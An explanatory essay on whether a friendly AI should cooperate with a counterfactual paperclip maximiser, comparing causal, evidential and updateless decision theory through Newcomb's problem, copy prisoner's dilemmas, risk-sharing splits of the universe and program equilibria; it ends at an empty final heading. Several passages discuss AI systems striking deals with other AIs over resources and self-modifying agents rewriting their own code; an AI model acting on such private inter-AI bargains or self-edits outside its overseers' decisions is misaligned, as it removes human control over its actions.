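# Counterfactual cooperation between AI systems with different values: what causal, evidential and updateless decision theory say

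## What is being asked, and what does each theory tell an agent to maximise?

In counterfactual cooperation, an agent gives something up for the goals of another agent that would have existed if a past event had gone differently, because that other agent would have done the same. This is a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. It comes up most naturally for AI systems because two programs can reason in exactly the same way but pursue different goals.

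Linda Linsefors posed the question in November 2017 in *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. Alice, a computer scientist, has worked out how to build a superintelligent AI and how to give it human values. Her computer holds two files, each the seed of a superintelligent AI. One is a friendly AI, which shares human values, and the other is a paperclip maximiser, which wants only paperclips. The files are otherwise identical, so both AIs make decisions by the same procedure. Alice flips a coin, planning to start the friendly AI on heads and the paperclip maximiser on tails. It lands heads, so she starts the friendly AI, which learns some years later about the toss and the file she never ran. The question is whether the friendly AI should cooperate with the paperclip maximiser.

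It isn't obvious what cooperating would even consist of. One commenter under the post pictured the friendly AI building vaults full of paperclips wherever there is a surplus of aluminium. Had the coin landed tails, the paperclip maximiser, thinking identically, would have preserved semi-autonomous cities of humans "among the mountains of paperclips". Nobody delivers anything to anybody. The friendly AI has no use for the vaults, and the one agent that would have prized them does not exist. Each AI is the other's counterpart, the other party to the deal, which exists only if the coin lands the other way. (How much each could hope to gain depends on how it values extra resources, a calculation that needs some care of its own.)

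### Values, decision procedures and policies

Another commenter objected that a paperclip maximiser could never keep its side of such a bargain, because an AI that spared cities would have to be a different kind of unfriendly AI. The objector accepted the reply that being a paperclip maximiser specifies an agent's values but not its decision procedure. An agent's values determine which outcomes it prefers, and its decision procedure uses those values and its beliefs to make a choice. Two chess programs can run the same search code while one tries to win for White and the other for Black. A paperclip maximiser would spare a city, without any kindness towards humans, if its procedure concluded that sparing cities is part of the best way to get paperclips, counting the paperclips that a friendly AI would have made.

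Much of what follows also depends on the difference between an action and a policy. An action is what an agent does on one occasion, while a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, "build the vaults" is an action, and "if the coin landed heads, build the vaults; if tails, spare the cities" is a policy, though the agent only ever carries out one part of it.

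Choosing the best action and choosing the best policy can give different results. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a blackmail story. A researcher can perfectly predict a wealthy AI's behaviour from its source code, and has written a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million. The virus lies dormant for a day after release, and during that day the AI can stop it by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only when sure that the AI will pay. If the AI waits until it sees the virus and then chooses the best available action, it pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI compares policies instead, it finds that a policy of paying loses $100 million, while a policy of refusing loses nothing because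 the researcher never releases the virus. It therefore adopts the policy of refusing, and would stick to it even on seeing the virus, although refusing would then be the more expensive action.

The AI in the first version of the story updates before it chooses. A prior is a set of probabilities held before an observation, and updating means revising them afterwards. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), uses the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before any draw, the probability that the first ball is red is 5/10. If the first ball is red and is not put back, four of the remaining nine are red, so an agent that updates gives a probability of 4/9 that the next ball is red. Updating seems unobjectionable here, but it is harder to say whether the friendly AI should update in the same way on the news that the coin landed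 heads.

### Three rules for choosing

Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. The agent calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent values that outcome) by its probability and adding up the products. The probabilities depend on the option, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, and the theories disagree about what kind of dependence should count. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) borrow a phrase from the philosopher James Joyce to say that the theories agree on how to value prospects but disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate actions.

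All three rules can be written with a few symbols. Let *a* be an action, *o* a possible outcome, U(*o*) the utility of that outcome, and *x* everything the agent has observed. P is probability, a vertical bar means "given", and Σ means "add up over all possible outcomes *o*".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the action *a* with the largest value of

Σ P(*o* | *x*, *a*) · U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *x*, *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* given that the agent has observed *x* and does *a*. The agent supposes it has learned that it did *a* and revises all its beliefs to fit, including beliefs about things *a* could not affect. It then judges how good it expects the world to be. EDT recommends the act that the agent would most welcome learning it had done.

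Causal decision theory (CDT) says to choose the action *a* with the largest value of

Σ P(*o* | *x*, do(*a*)) · U(*o*)

The only new symbol is do(*a*), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It stands for an intervention that sets the action to *a* from outside. The agent updates its beliefs about whatever *a* causes and leaves its other beliefs unchanged.

An example from medicine shows what the do() changes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the EDT quantity as E(U | A = *a*), the average utility among people who in fact do *a*, and the CDT quantity as E(U(*a*)), the average utility there would be if everyone did *a*. He applies them to the "smoking lesion", a stock case in which a genetic lesion inclines people to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. Smokers will then get cancer more often than non-smokers even if smoking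 itself is harmless. Only the EDT quantity reflects this correlation. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is both pleasant and harmless, so an agent following CDT smokes, while one following EDT in its standard form refrains, which strikes most people as silly. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent that notices its own craving already has the evidence that it may have the lesion, so smoking adds no more, but the case has still greatly helped CDT's reputation.

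Updateless decision theory (UDT) ranges over policies. Write *f* for a policy and *f*(*x*) for the action it assigns to observation *x*. UDT says to choose the policy *f* with the largest value of

Σ P(*o* | *f*) · U(*o*)

and then to do *f*(*x*). This follows the compact statement by McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, of a version that Dai calls UDT1.1. Dai's original version compared only the possible outputs for the input the agent had actually received. The later one compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs.

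The observation *x* no longer appears in the sum, and the probabilities are those of the prior, whatever the agent sees. The agent uses its observation only at the end, to look up which line of its policy applies. In ordinary cases, it does as well as an agent that updates. In Dai's urn, the policy with the best average score is "after any sequence of draws, announce the share of red among the balls that remain". An agent following it announces 4/9 after a first red ball, as an updating agent would. The two approaches can recommend different actions when what happens after one observation depends on what the agent would do after another, as in the blackmail story.

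The other novelty is in P(*o* | *f*), the probability that the world turns out as *o* if the agent's decision algorithm implements *f*. If a second machine runs the same algorithm, or a predictor works out what the algorithm will do, their behaviour changes along with *f* in this calculation, even with no causal path between them and the agent. In McAllister's statement, a function called "mathematical intuition" supplies these probabilities, but how it should work is unresolved. Dai assumed that the agent has such a function and listed reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem, and five years later Soares and Fallenstein still knew of no fully satisfactory account. It is clear enough what the function should return for exact copies and reliable predictors, but not for two agents that merely resemble each other. (EDT has a smaller gap, because the probabilities given *a*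 are undefined if an agent is certain that it will not do *a*.) In functional decision theory (FDT), the close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, the agent also considers what would follow if its decision algorithm had a different output.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case that divides the theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B or both boxes. A predictor, whom later writers often call Omega, has already forecast the choice and left. She put the million in box B only if she forecast that the agent would take only that box. In Yudkowsky and Soares' version, her forecasts are right 99% of the time.

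An agent following EDT takes one box. Given that it does, the probability that the million is there is 0.99, so its expected payoff is $990,000. Given that it takes both, the probability is 0.01, so its expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

A CDT agent assigns probability *p* to box B being full. Its choice cannot change what is in the box, so *p* is the same whether it takes one box or both. Taking only box B has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. The predictor can follow this reasoning too and leaves box B empty, so such agents usually get $1,000.

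UDT recommends taking one box. The agent observes nothing that bears on its choice, so a policy here is a single act, and the expected payoffs are the same as for EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. But EDT treats the act as evidence about what the predictor foresaw, while UDT treats the forecast as a second place where the output of the agent's algorithm appears. Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference to argue that an agent can consistently take one box and also smoke, since the predictor models the agent's decision procedure and the lesion does not.

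Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers usually end up richer, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz grants that almost everyone who takes one box in such a game leaves with $1 million and that most people who take both leave with $1,000. He still considers taking both rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, and he thinks the one-boxers were luckier in what the predictor had put in front of them. The winnings don't settle the dispute, which is over whether to compare people who choose differently or the options open to one person whose boxes are already filled. Sjölander reported in 2026 that decades of debate over such problems had produced no consensus.

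### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The prisoner's dilemma brings the same dispute closer to Alice's two files. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Now let the other player be an exact copy of the agent, in a separate room, with no communication. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares the agent receives:

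| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy in place of the predictor, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same. CDT again recommends defecting, because defecting is worth $1,000 more for any fixed probability *p* that the copy cooperates. Both copies reason this way, so each gets $1,000. EDT recommends cooperating, because an agent that learns it has cooperated also learns that its copy has. The 2025 paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this reasoning for two copies of an AI agent. Each correctly predicts that the other will match its decision, so it cooperates to increase its own reward. UDT also recommends cooperating, because a single algorithm produces both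 moves. Each player gets $1 million if the algorithm returns "cooperate" and $1,000 if it returns "defect".

Each of these agents wants only money for itself, and cooperates only if it expects to get more by doing so.

The copy need not be perfect either. Soares and Fallenstein suggest an opponent that matches the agent's move 90% of the time, in a game where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 conditional on cooperating, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 conditional on defecting, so an agent following EDT still cooperates. An agent following CDT compares 2*p* for cooperating with 2*p* + 1 for defecting, where *p* is the probability that the opponent cooperates, and still defects.

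The case against CDT looks stronger here than in Newcomb's problem. If both players run the same deterministic program on identical inputs, the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects cannot occur, yet CDT's argument for defecting relies on them. Many decision theorists accept the argument anyway, because they think nothing the agent does will change the other player's choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which studies language models in games of this sort, still describes as controversial the reasoning that one should cooperate because one's partner decides the same way.

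### Only one of the two exists

Alice's two AIs resemble the copies in separate rooms in the prisoner's dilemma. They share a decision procedure and cannot communicate, and before the toss each might well prefer a world in which both would give something up to one in which neither would. Unlike the copies, they have different values, but the larger difference is that both players in the prisoner's dilemma exist. When the agent cooperates, there is a copy in the other room whose cooperation gives the agent a million dollars.

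When the friendly AI decides whether to cooperate, its observations *x* include the fact that the coin landed heads. In the problem as Linsefors states it, nothing else in the universe resembles the paperclip maximiser. Given *x*, the probability that Alice started the paperclip maximiser is therefore zero, and so is the probability that it spared a human city. Cooperating would use up aluminium and gain nothing in return in this world. CDT and EDT both evaluate actions given *x*, so they assign tails no weight. UDT evaluates policies from the prior, where tails still has probability one half. One commenter under *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* guessed that agents using updateless or functional decision theory may cooperate, while agents using causal or evidential decision theory would not.

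## When would both agents gain from a deal made before the coin lands?

Even for an updateless agent, whether a policy of helping its counterpart is worthwhile depends on how much each side can expect to get from the other. This is easiest to work out by treating the arrangement as insurance. A homeowner pays a premium in years without a fire in order to get money in a year with one. Similarly, the friendly AI gives up part of the universe if the coin lands heads, and in return humans get part of it if the coin lands tails.

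Nobody signs this contract, because before the toss both AIs are only files on Alice's computer. One can still ask whether it would have been good for human values and for paperclips, judged before the toss (*ex ante*) rather than after it (*ex post*).

### The 40/60 deal

Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) suggested in the comments under *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* that, whichever AI runs, humanity should get 40% of the universe and the other 60% should become paperclips. He argued that humans would be better off with a certain 40% than with a 50% chance of everything, while the paperclip maximiser presumably cares only about the expected number of paperclips.

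Suppose each side values the whole universe at 1 and none of it at 0, and humans value a share *h* of it at √*h*. The square root is just an illustration of diminishing returns, where each further unit adds less value than the one before. The first quarter of the universe is worth 0.5 to humans, and the remaining three quarters add another 0.5. The other side values paperclips linearly, so 60% of the universe is worth 0.6 to it.

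Without a deal, each side has an equal chance of a utility of 1 or 0, so each expects 0.5. With the deal, humans get √0.4 ≈ 0.63 for certain and the paperclip side gets 0.60. Both do better, even though the deal doesn't add any resources.

Each AI could also break the deal, so there are four cases. This table gives the *ex ante* expectations:

| | Paperclip maximiser would share | Paperclip maximiser would take everything |
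|---|---|---|
| **Friendly AI would share** | Humans 0.63, paperclips 0.60 | Humans 0.32, paperclips 0.80 |
| **Friendly AI would take everything** | Humans 0.82, paperclips 0.30 | Humans 0.50, paperclips 0.50 |

In the bottom left cell, if the coin lands heads, the friendly AI keeps the whole universe, which is worth 1 to humans. If it lands tails, the paperclip maximiser hands over 40%, which is worth 0.63 to humans. The average for humans is 0.82. The paperclip maximiser gets nothing on heads and 0.6 on tails, which averages 0.30.

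This is a prisoner's dilemma. Humans expect 0.18 more if the friendly AI takes everything, whatever the paperclip maximiser would do, and the paperclip side likewise expects 0.20 more if its AI takes everything. Yet both sides prefer the top left cell to the bottom right one. By sharing, the friendly AI costs humans 0.18 in expectation and gives the paperclip side 0.30. The paperclip maximiser's sharing costs its own side 0.20 and gives humans 0.32. Each side pays less than it receives, provided that both would pay. (How either AI could know that the other would have kept the deal is a separate problem.)

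### Which splits would both sides accept?

Both sides do better than with no deal if humans are guaranteed a share *h* of between 25% and 50% of the universe, so 40% is only one example. Humans gain if √*h* is greater than 0.5, which means *h* must be more than 25%. The paperclip side gains if 1 − *h* is greater than 0.5, so *h* must be less than 50%.

The same reasoning works for a biased coin. If the friendly AI has a chance *p* of being switched on, humans' expected utility without a deal is *p*, so they gain from a deal if √*h* > *p*, or *h* > *p*². The paperclip side's is 1 − *p*, so it gains if 1 − *h* > 1 − *p*, or *h* < *p*. Both sides therefore gain when the human share is between *p*² and *p*. With a 10% chance of a friendly AI, that range is 1% to 10%, and with a 90% chance it is 81% to 90%. The range is widest for a fair coin and shrinks to nothing as the result becomes certain,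 because there is then no risk to insure against.

So the side with the better odds gets better terms. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) finds the same for rival factions racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. A faction should accept a compromise only if it expects to get at least as much as it would by continuing to compete, so such bargains favour the powerful, whether or not that seems fair.

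Choosing one share within the range takes a further principle. The best known is the Nash bargaining solution, which Tomasik also uses. It picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. For a fair coin that product is

(√*h* − 0.5) × (0.5 − *h*)

The product of the two agents' gains from the deal is largest when √*h* = (1 + √7)/6 ≈ 0.608, which makes the human share about 37%. Humans then get 0.61 and paperclips 0.63.

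Other principles give different answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post about cooperation between agents too far apart to interact, recommends weighting value systems so that all of them get the same expected gain. On the scale used here, that makes the human share 38%. The difference is tiny, but it matters because two agents that can't communicate have to arrive at the same number separately. Slepnev set this difficulty aside by assuming that both parties know of a single optimal deal. Alice's two AIs are unusually well placed to find one, since they reason identically and would presumably settle on the same principle.

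### Why the split is the same on heads and tails

Slepnev's deal gives humans 40% however the coin lands. Giving them 70% on heads and 10% on tails would also average 40%, and would let each AI keep most of what it controls. The paperclip side would be indifferent between the two deals, because its expected utility is 0.60 in both. Humans would do worse under the uneven split because they, unlike the paperclip side, are risk-averse. Their expected utility would be ½√0.7 + ½√0.1 ≈ 0.58, compared with 0.63 from the constant split.

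This is a simple case of a standard result about risk sharing. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied insurance companies that trade risks among themselves. An arrangement is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. According to *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025), Borch found that every efficient arrangement amounts to pooling all the risks and then dividing the total. The amount a company receives depends on the size of the pool, not on which company's policyholders had a bad year. In Alice's case the pool is one universe whichever way the coin lands, so the division should be the same too.

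Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, gives the condition behind this. The ratio between the parties' marginal utilities (the value to each of a little more) must be the same in every outcome. A little more of the universe is worth 1/(2√*h*) per unit to humans and always 1 to the paperclip maximiser, so the ratio is the same on heads and tails only if *h* is the same on both.

The weights can take any positive values, so efficiency alone doesn't determine how much each side should get. A 40% share corresponds to weighting human value about 1.26 times as heavily as paperclip value. An AI that weighted the two equally, by maximising the sum of the utilities, would choose a 25% share, at which humans gain nothing from the deal.

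The constant split also requires the pool to be the same size however the coin lands. Economists call this having no aggregate uncertainty. *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (Echenique and Pourbabaee, 2024) starts from such a case, with two agents, two possible states and a total of $1 million in each state. Suppose instead that the friendly AI would end up with 100 galaxies on heads and the paperclip maximiser with only 80 on tails. Borch's condition implies that a party with linear returns should carry all the risk. Humans would then get the same number of galaxies either way, say 40, and paperclips would get 60 on heads and 40 on tails.

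### Are diminishing returns a mistake?

All the gains so far come from the curve in human value. One commenter objected that the resulting risk aversion is "a bug, not a feature", and that humans would serve their own values better if they modified themselves to be risk-neutral. If that's right, a friendly AI that had worked out what humans really want would see no point in the insurance.

Slepnev replied that by risk aversion he meant only diminishing returns from a resource. Suppose you need bread and would also like a circus ticket, and each costs a dollar. With one dollar you buy the bread. You would rather have a dollar for certain than a 60% chance of two dollars, as long as the bread is worth more than one and a half times as much to you as the ticket. Becoming risk-neutral about money would therefore raise your risk of starvation. Slepnev expects most value systems as complicated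 as ours to have diminishing returns from material resources, because the most important needs get filled first.

The objector accepted this but had been thinking of something else, which a third commenter illustrated. Some people prefer a certain €100 to a 99% chance of €105, yet also prefer a 66% chance of €105 to a 67% chance of €100. If getting nothing is worth 0, the first preference implies that €100 is worth more than 0.99 times as much as €105, and the second implies that it is worth less than about 0.985 times as much. No assignment of values fits both, so these people are not maximising expected utility. Someone who picks the €100 in both cases may be.

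The objector has a point about everyday human behaviour. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, argue that managers are often risk-averse by mistake and could correct this by reflecting more. But their argument concerns modest risks, and a 50% chance of losing the universe is not modest. Consistency doesn't push an agent towards linear returns either. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI whose returns diminish so steeply that it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. The AI satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, even though this preference looks absurd, so nobody can exploit it with the usual sequences of bets that guarantee a loss. Slepnev's humans need returns that diminish far less steeply than this AI's.

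The size of the world might make the curve nearly straight. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that, under certain circumstances, many theories of value that don't simply add up the good in each life can still behave like theories that do. To see how this could happen with the square root, suppose that humans, or beings humans care about in the same way, already have a hundred universes' worth of resources elsewhere, and that the square root applies to the total. Winning this universe would raise its value from √100 = 10 to √101 ≈ 10.05, and the curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch. The smallest share worth accepting in place of the coin toss then rises from 25% to about 49.9%, which leaves almost nothing to gain from a deal. A friendly AI whose values are about the survival and flourishing of these particular humans would be unaffected, so much depends on which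 kind of values humans turn out to have.

### When there is nothing to gain

Now suppose both sides have linear returns, share the same beliefs about the coin, and have one resource to divide. If a deal gives humans an average share *h* across heads and tails, the paperclip side expects 1 − *h*. Humans gain only if *h* is above one half, and the paperclip side gains only if it is below, so they can't both gain.

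Tomasik makes this point with a paperclip maximiser that has twice the power of a staple maximiser. If both have linear returns, they are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third and a contest with those chances of winning everything. (Wei Dai has a paperclips-and-staples case of his own, in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin.)

A deal is harder still when an agent has increasing returns. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain whose value is the square of its size. It would prefer a half chance of all the matter, worth 0.5, to a guaranteed half, worth 0.25. It could still make a deal with an agent whose value is the square root of its share, but there would be little room to bargain, because the first agent would need a guaranteed share above 71% and the second wouldn't accept less than 25%.

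If the paperclip maximiser had diminishing returns too, many more splits would be worth agreeing to. With square-root utility on both sides, any human share between 25% and 75% benefits both agents, and an even split gives each a utility of 0.71. Tomasik notes that one risk-averse side is enough for a deal, just as insurers that aren't risk-averse about ordinary losses do business with risk-averse customers.

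The two agents also have nothing to gain from a deal when their goals are strictly opposed. For example, an AI might want humans to have as little value as possible and score each outcome as 1 − √*h*. Its expected score and the humans' always add up to 1, whatever the deal, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

The paperclip maximiser and humans can both gain from a deal because their goals differ without being strictly opposed. The maximiser would kill everyone for the atoms, but it has nothing against humans. Although it ranks every possible division of the universe in the opposite order from humans, it doesn't rank *gambles* in the opposite order, since both sides prefer a certain 40/60 split to the coin toss. If their goals were strictly opposed, no deal could benefit both.

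### Gains that don't need diminishing returns

Two linear agents can still gain from a deal if there is more than one kind of resource to divide. Tomasik's example is a race between a paperclip maximiser, which mostly needs planets for their iron and carbon, and a faction that wants to run happy simulations and mostly needs stars for energy. For an agent with linear returns, a half chance of the universe is worth the same as owning half of it, so the deal is like a trade in which each side starts with half the planets and half the stars, then swaps what it needs less for what it needs more. Suppose stars make up 80% of the universe's value for the simulation faction and planets 20%, with the proportions reversed for the paperclip maximiser. If whichever side wins gives the stars to simulations and the planets to paperclips, each side gets 0.8 of the value it places on the whole universe,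 instead of an expected 0.5 without the deal.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord compares trade between people with different moral views to two children who would each prefer the other's packed lunch. The vaults and cities that the commenter under Linsefors' post described work the same way. Neither AI has to give up much, and the cities could be worth a great deal to humans.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists more differences that make trade worthwhile. One group may care more about nearby resources than distant ones. If most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. Two groups may also be able to use the same resources at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about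 wisdom could agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. Tomasik gives a similar example in which someone finds a way to fit paperclips inside staples.

But Forethought doubts that such gains will be large between agents whose values have linear returns and who care equally about resources everywhere and at all times. Each agent is likely to want matter arranged in one very particular way, and a compromise between two such arrangements may be worth little to either. Similar goals don't help. Two people who both care about worship but have different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Likewise, a friendly AI that wants to fill the universe with one precise kind of happy mind would gain less from a deal with a paperclip maximiser than would a friendly AI that wants some room for humans and doesn't much mind what happens elsewhere.

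Chance can create another opportunity for a deal if it affects the world as well as which agent is in charge. The Center on Long-Term Risk's post gives the example of two brothers sharing a pizza. Before they know who will be hungrier, it makes sense for both to promise the hungrier one more. Similarly, suppose that a heads universe could yield 3 units of paperclip value or 1 of human value, while a tails universe could yield 3 units of human value or 1 of paperclip value. If each AI serves its own goal, each side expects 0.5. If each serves the other's goal, each side expects 1.5, even with linear returns. A coin toss that only decided which file Alice ran wouldn't create this gain, because both of her AIs would face the same universe.

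Both agents can also gain when they disagree about the odds. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of two people about to share a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting it gives each of them 20. If they instead bet on the colour, with the first getting the whole cake if it's red and the second getting it if it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

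Disagreement about who will be in charge can also prevent a deal. Suppose each side believes its own AI has a 70% chance of being switched on. Humans with square-root values would then want at least 49% of the universe guaranteed, and the paperclip side would want at least 70%, which adds up to more than the whole universe. Tomasik suggests that such disagreement is one reason animals and countries fight when they could split the prize. If both sides were pessimistic about their own chances, a deal would be easier to reach than if they agreed on the odds. Neither case applies to Alice's two files, because they differ only in their goals and so presumably have the same prior, and both would give a fair coin even odds.

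## What does causal decision theory say after the coin has landed?

A friendly AI that follows CDT keeps the whole universe for humans. The 40/60 deal would require it to turn 60% of the universe into paperclips, which would lower the value to humans from 1 to about 0.63. In return, the paperclip maximiser would have spared 40% for humans if the coin had landed tails. But the coin landed heads, and making paperclips now can't cause anything in an outcome that never happened.

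A CDT agent would refuse even if it hadn't seen the coin and still gave tails a probability of one half. Its act has no effect on what the paperclip maximiser would do on tails, so it would face the prisoner's dilemma from the 40/60 deal and take everything. The agent therefore has two separate reasons to refuse. It knows that the coin landed heads, and it treats its counterpart's choice as independent of its own.

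This verdict is easier to defend than taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz traces the simplest argument for two-boxing to Could-Have-Done-Better, the principle that you shouldn't choose an act when you know that a particular alternative would leave you better off. One-boxers break this principle but usually get a million dollars, so they can ask two-boxers, "If you're so rational, why aincha rich?" That objection doesn't apply to the friendly AI. Among friendly AIs that find the coin landed heads, those that keep everything leave humans with the whole universe, while those that cooperate leave them with 40%. Humans benefit from cooperation only if the coin lands tails, and in Linsefors' problem there is no world where it did.

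A CDT agent can even admit that it would have liked a deal. Yudkowsky, in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, quotes James Joyce's story of Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000 in a Newcomb problem, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel grants that she would be better off as Irene's type, but she envies Irene's options and still thinks Irene chose badly. The friendly AI can likewise agree that a binding deal before the toss would have been good for humans, yet see no reason to act as though somebody had made one.

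Opponents think this is too narrow. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares judge a whole pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. A CDT agent can accept that standard when it can cause the pattern, which raises the question of what it would do before the toss.

### Two designers, two files

CDT agents are willing to make binding agreements in advance. *Even if we lose, we win* gives the example of two players who each have $10 and whose utility is the logarithm of their money. A coin toss will give one of them another $10. Each player's expected utility is ½ ln 20 + ½ ln 10 ≈ 2.65, but if they agree that the winner will pay the loser $5, it rises to ln 15 ≈ 2.71. A CDT player signs an enforceable contract before the toss because her signature secures the other player's, but she would not sign it after winning.

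Alice's AIs don't exist before the toss, so somebody else has to bind them. Suppose one designer, who cares about humans, writes the friendly AI's file, and another, who wants only paperclips, writes the paperclip maximiser's. Both designers follow CDT, and each can give an AI instructions that it can't change.

If neither can see the other's code, they are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the AIs. Both write "take everything", and each expects 0.50. Both can commit before the toss, but committing can't change what is in the other's file. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about copies. A programmer writing the algorithm that both copies will run should make it cooperate, but if a programmer can change one copy's code after the copying, CDT recommends making that copy defect.

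The answer changes if the code is visible. Suppose the human side's designer goes first and publishes a file that shares if the other file shares, and otherwise takes everything. Her rival expects 0.60 from writing a file that shares and 0.50 from writing one that doesn't, so he writes one that shares, and humans get 0.63. If she had promised to share unconditionally, he would have taken everything and left humans with 0.32. Each step relies only on ordinary cause and effect. Going first also gives her an advantage, because she could offer paperclips barely more than half the universe and he would still accept.

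If they write at the same time, and each AI will read the other's file before acting, they are playing what *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls an open-source game. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither author gains by changing their program, because the other program would then defect. But *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so visible code doesn't guarantee cooperation. CliqueBot is also too strict for Alice's files, which aren't identical because they have different goals. A usable version would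 have to ignore that difference.

However the designers reach the deal, the AI that runs must not be free to choose by CDT once the coin has landed. After heads, the friendly AI reads the file of an AI that will never run and finds that this other AI would have shared. Keeping the deal then means giving up 60% of the universe for no benefit that the friendly AI can still cause, so an AI choosing by CDT would refuse.

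A single author could bind both AIs to cooperate without bargaining. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, observes that CDT agents won't cooperate with agents they have no causal connection to, but that a common ancestor would want them all bound to cooperate. This assumes the ancestor cares about what each agent wants. If Alice cared only about humans, she would do better to make the second file friendly as well.

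### Can the AI bind itself?

An AI that can edit its own code might try to supply the missing commitment. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that is about to play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If it does nothing, both copies will defect and it will get a payoff of 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy inherits the change and it gets 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite. Once it has been copied, the agent sees no point in a rewrite because editing its own code would leave the copy's unchanged, even though the copy is reasoning in exactly the same way.

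Yudkowsky works out what such an agent would turn itself into if it gained the power to edit its code at 7am. If Omega's forecast comes from a scan at 8am, the agent wants its later self to take one box, because the edit will affect what the scan shows. If the scan took place at 6am, it wants its later self to take both boxes, because the edit can't change a scan that Omega already has. Omega can forecast equally well from either scan, because the 6am scan is enough to predict the edit. The agent treats the scans differently only because the edit affects the later one. *Son of CDT*, named after the nickname for the rewritten agent, says that the moment of its creation has "magical significance" for that agent. The rewritten agent treats a forecast as beyond its influence if the forecast comes from an old copy of the code, even if somebody makes it next year.

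Soares and Fallenstein show that this can be expensive with another version of the virus case, in which the researcher has the AI's original code from before the AI could edit itself. If the AI would commit itself never to pay, the researcher could foresee this and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent thinks its commitment can't affect what the researcher concludes from the old code. If it is sure that the virus is coming anyway, it prefers paying $100 million to losing $150 million, and would pay as much as $49 million to avoid making the commitment.

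The friendly AI is in a similar position from its first moment. The paperclip maximiser's choice on tails would have depended on the files as they stood before the toss, and the friendly AI starts running only afterwards. It may well rewrite itself to honour similar deals about future tosses, if its partners will examine the new code, but it would make an exception for the toss that created it. Armstrong argues elsewhere that it is too late for any agent that exists to insure against never existing.

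Critics count this instability against CDT. Yudkowsky's agent would pay $100 before Omega's visit for an assistant who will force it to leave the extra $1,000 behind, then another $100 afterwards to send the assistant away. Schwarz reports a related argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, that whatever supports Could-Have-Done-Better for single acts also supports a version for sequences of acts. These are good reasons to doubt CDT as a general theory, but they have less force against its verdict here. The friendly AI didn't exist before the toss, so it never wanted the deal and isn't changing its mind.

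### Could the friendly AI be inside a prediction?

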